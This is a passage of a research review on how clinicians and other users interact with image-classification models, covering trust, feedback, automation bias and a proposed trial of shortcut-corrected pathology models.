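An earlier experiment let people control the model's attention instead of its concepts. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) used a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches from its training images. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer, which was right about half the time. Some saw only a fixed explanation, while others could also choose patches on a 7 by 7 grid and see what the classifier predicted from them.

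Accuracy was 72.7% with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the grid, a difference that was not significant. When the classifier was wrong, participants noticed only about 60% of the time with either version.

People seem to have taken a stable answer as a sign that the classifier was right. Participants rejected a wrong answer 53% of the time when choosing new patches did not change it, and 65% of the time when the new patches led the classifier to the right species. Trusting stable answers could make a shortcut harder to notice. A colour cast covers every patch of a tissue slide, so a model that relies on it would probably give the same answer whichever patches the pathologist chose.

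All of these experiments tested changes to single cases, which leave the model unchanged. The results show how well people can use a model's reasons to override it, but not whether they decide better after a lasting correction. A lasting correction requires no effort from users on each case, so it would also help the third of people who never use the controls.

### Giving feedback and judging the model

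An expert who gives feedback for a lasting correction may later use the corrected model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on how giving feedback changes people's opinion of a system. The system was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned from the feedback, although many participants believed that it did. The experiments therefore measured the effect of giving feedback separately from the effect of using a better model.

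In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which the system had supposedly looked for faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. On average, participants rated the system as less accurate in the third round than in the first, and those who had corrected boxes thought it had worsened more than the others did. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

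Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered trust, but trust scores in this experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. The claim better fits their earlier 2020 study, which found lower trust and supplied part of the data for this experiment.

The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject of each passage and listed the five words that most influenced its choice. One group only reviewed the results, another corrected the subject and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All the groups, including the one that gave no feedback, thought the system was getting better.

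Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how subjective the task is. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so every correction reminds the user of an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so a reviewer may gradually come to agree with the system's choices. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment. The text system also gave reasons for its answers, while the face detector showed only boxes, which could also explain the difference.

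If they are right, the type of shortcut will affect how experts see the corrected model. Outlining a watermark is much like correcting a box, and an expert who has outlined hundreds of them might underrate a model that no longer uses them. Deciding whether a faint tint is a legitimate sign of disease is more subjective, and an expert who does this might believe the model has improved when the correction has failed. In both cases the developer should show the expert the model's accuracy on each group before and after the correction.

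### What radiologists want from feedback tools

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who use AI daily to read chest X-rays, and with ten specialists who develop such systems. The radiologists considered it essential to have a way to give feedback. They wanted to mark a result as right or wrong, show where the error was and add an optional short comment, without leaving the screen where they read the X-ray.

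They complained mainly about recurring errors, such as a model mistaking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease. "If the AI keeps misreading the same obvious things, it feels unreliable," one of them said. The developers wanted more detail, including the type of error and its likely cause, but they knew that radiologists would not accept much extra work. One pointed out that one extra click becomes 100 clicks for a doctor who does the task 100 times.

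These requests fit some corrections better than others. If a radiologist marks a monitor lead on an image, the developer could turn the marked area into a mask for a loss penalty, but if the radiologist only marks the answer wrong, the developer doesn't learn what misled the model. Radiologists would also mostly report wrong answers, so their feedback would seldom reveal a shortcut that usually gives the right one. The interviews record what people say they want, and nobody tested whether such a tool would improve their diagnoses.

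Many of the radiologists preferred to read the X-ray before switching on the AI's findings. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research that gives this preference some support. Clinicians in that research deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

### Physicians who followed wrong labels

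Most of the people Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed thought that doctors more often trust AI too little than too much. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found excessive trust in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

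In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero.

| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
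| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from how many patients in each group received the drug. To discover the error, the physician had to compare treated and untreated patients under each label, but only about three patients labelled highly sensitive went untreated.

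In the second experiment, the physicians left more patients untreated, and these patients recovered as often as the treated ones. The physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective.

The task was artificial. The physicians knew only what the experiment showed them about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been sensible given so little information. A pathologist looking at a slide has far more information. Still, the result is a reason not to wait for users to discover a shortcut during ordinary work, because a model's advice can change which evidence they see.

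### Explanations that reveal the shortcut

Correcting the model would matter less if clinicians could recognise a shortcut from its explanation and discount the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which some of the models were deliberately biased. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states assessed patients with the help of AI predictions, and only some of the clinicians saw explanations, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

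The biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses considerably worse. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed a model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help the clinicians recover. This result is the best available evidence that a hospital should correct the model instead of expecting doctors to work around the fault.

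Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant. The reviewers rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies they examined as having a low risk of bias.

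A hospital could also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, for example whenever a detector finds the confounder. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding some predictions from hospital clinicians. This reduced the harm from following bad advice but increased false negatives, a serious drawback when the task is to find cancer.

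### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have had clinicians work with a model before and after someone removed a shortcut from it. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues comes closest, but it varied the explanations and the bias and did not test a correction.

For the tissue slides, such a trial could randomly assign pathologists to work without a model, with the original model or with the corrected one. The slides should include all four combinations of diagnosis and tint in equal numbers. The main result would be the pathologists' accuracy on each combination, because a correction should raise accuracy on the rare slides and may slightly lower it on the common ones. The researchers should also record how often pathologists follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, to show whether the correction changed p and q.

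On the symmetric Camelyon17 slides, the direction penalty RR-ClArC raised the model's accuracy on the worst group from 9.2% to 68.7%. People in the sparrow study decided correctly 89% of the time when the model was right (p) and 60% of the time when it was wrong (q). If pathologists did the same, their accuracy on slides like these would rise from roughly 63% to 80%. A study would need about 100 independent decisions with each model, corrected and uncorrected, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level.

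The possible harm is much harder to measure. If the model's accuracy on common slides fell from 99% to 93.9%, the pathologists' accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 points, and detecting that would take more than 7,000 decisions with each model. In both cases, the number of decisions needed would really be higher, because decisions by the same pathologist are not independent. These figures are only a starting point for planning, since the sparrow study used paid online participants judging unfamiliar birds, whereas pathologists know their slides and may catch more of the model's errors.

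The researchers would have to avoid telling pathologists in advance that the model might be faulty, because those who expected faults would check it more carefully than usual. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 paired decisions from 46 physicians, whose invitations did not reveal that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The researchers could later tell some of the pathologists that the model had been corrected, to test whether the announcement alone makes them less careful.

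The trial should also test pathologists without the model, both before and after they use it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments with a simulated diagnosis task, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was removed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* discusses a case study in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently without intending to. A pathologist who has used the uncorrected model for a year may likewise have learned to associate purple with cancer, and correcting the model would not undo that.

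The trial should assign the original and corrected models to separate groups of pathologists. If every pathologist used the original model first and the corrected one second, habits from the first period could carry over and hide some of the correction's benefit, while practice with the slides could exaggerate it. A further group could give the feedback used for the correction and then work with the corrected model, which would show whether helping to correct a model changes how much a pathologist relies on it.
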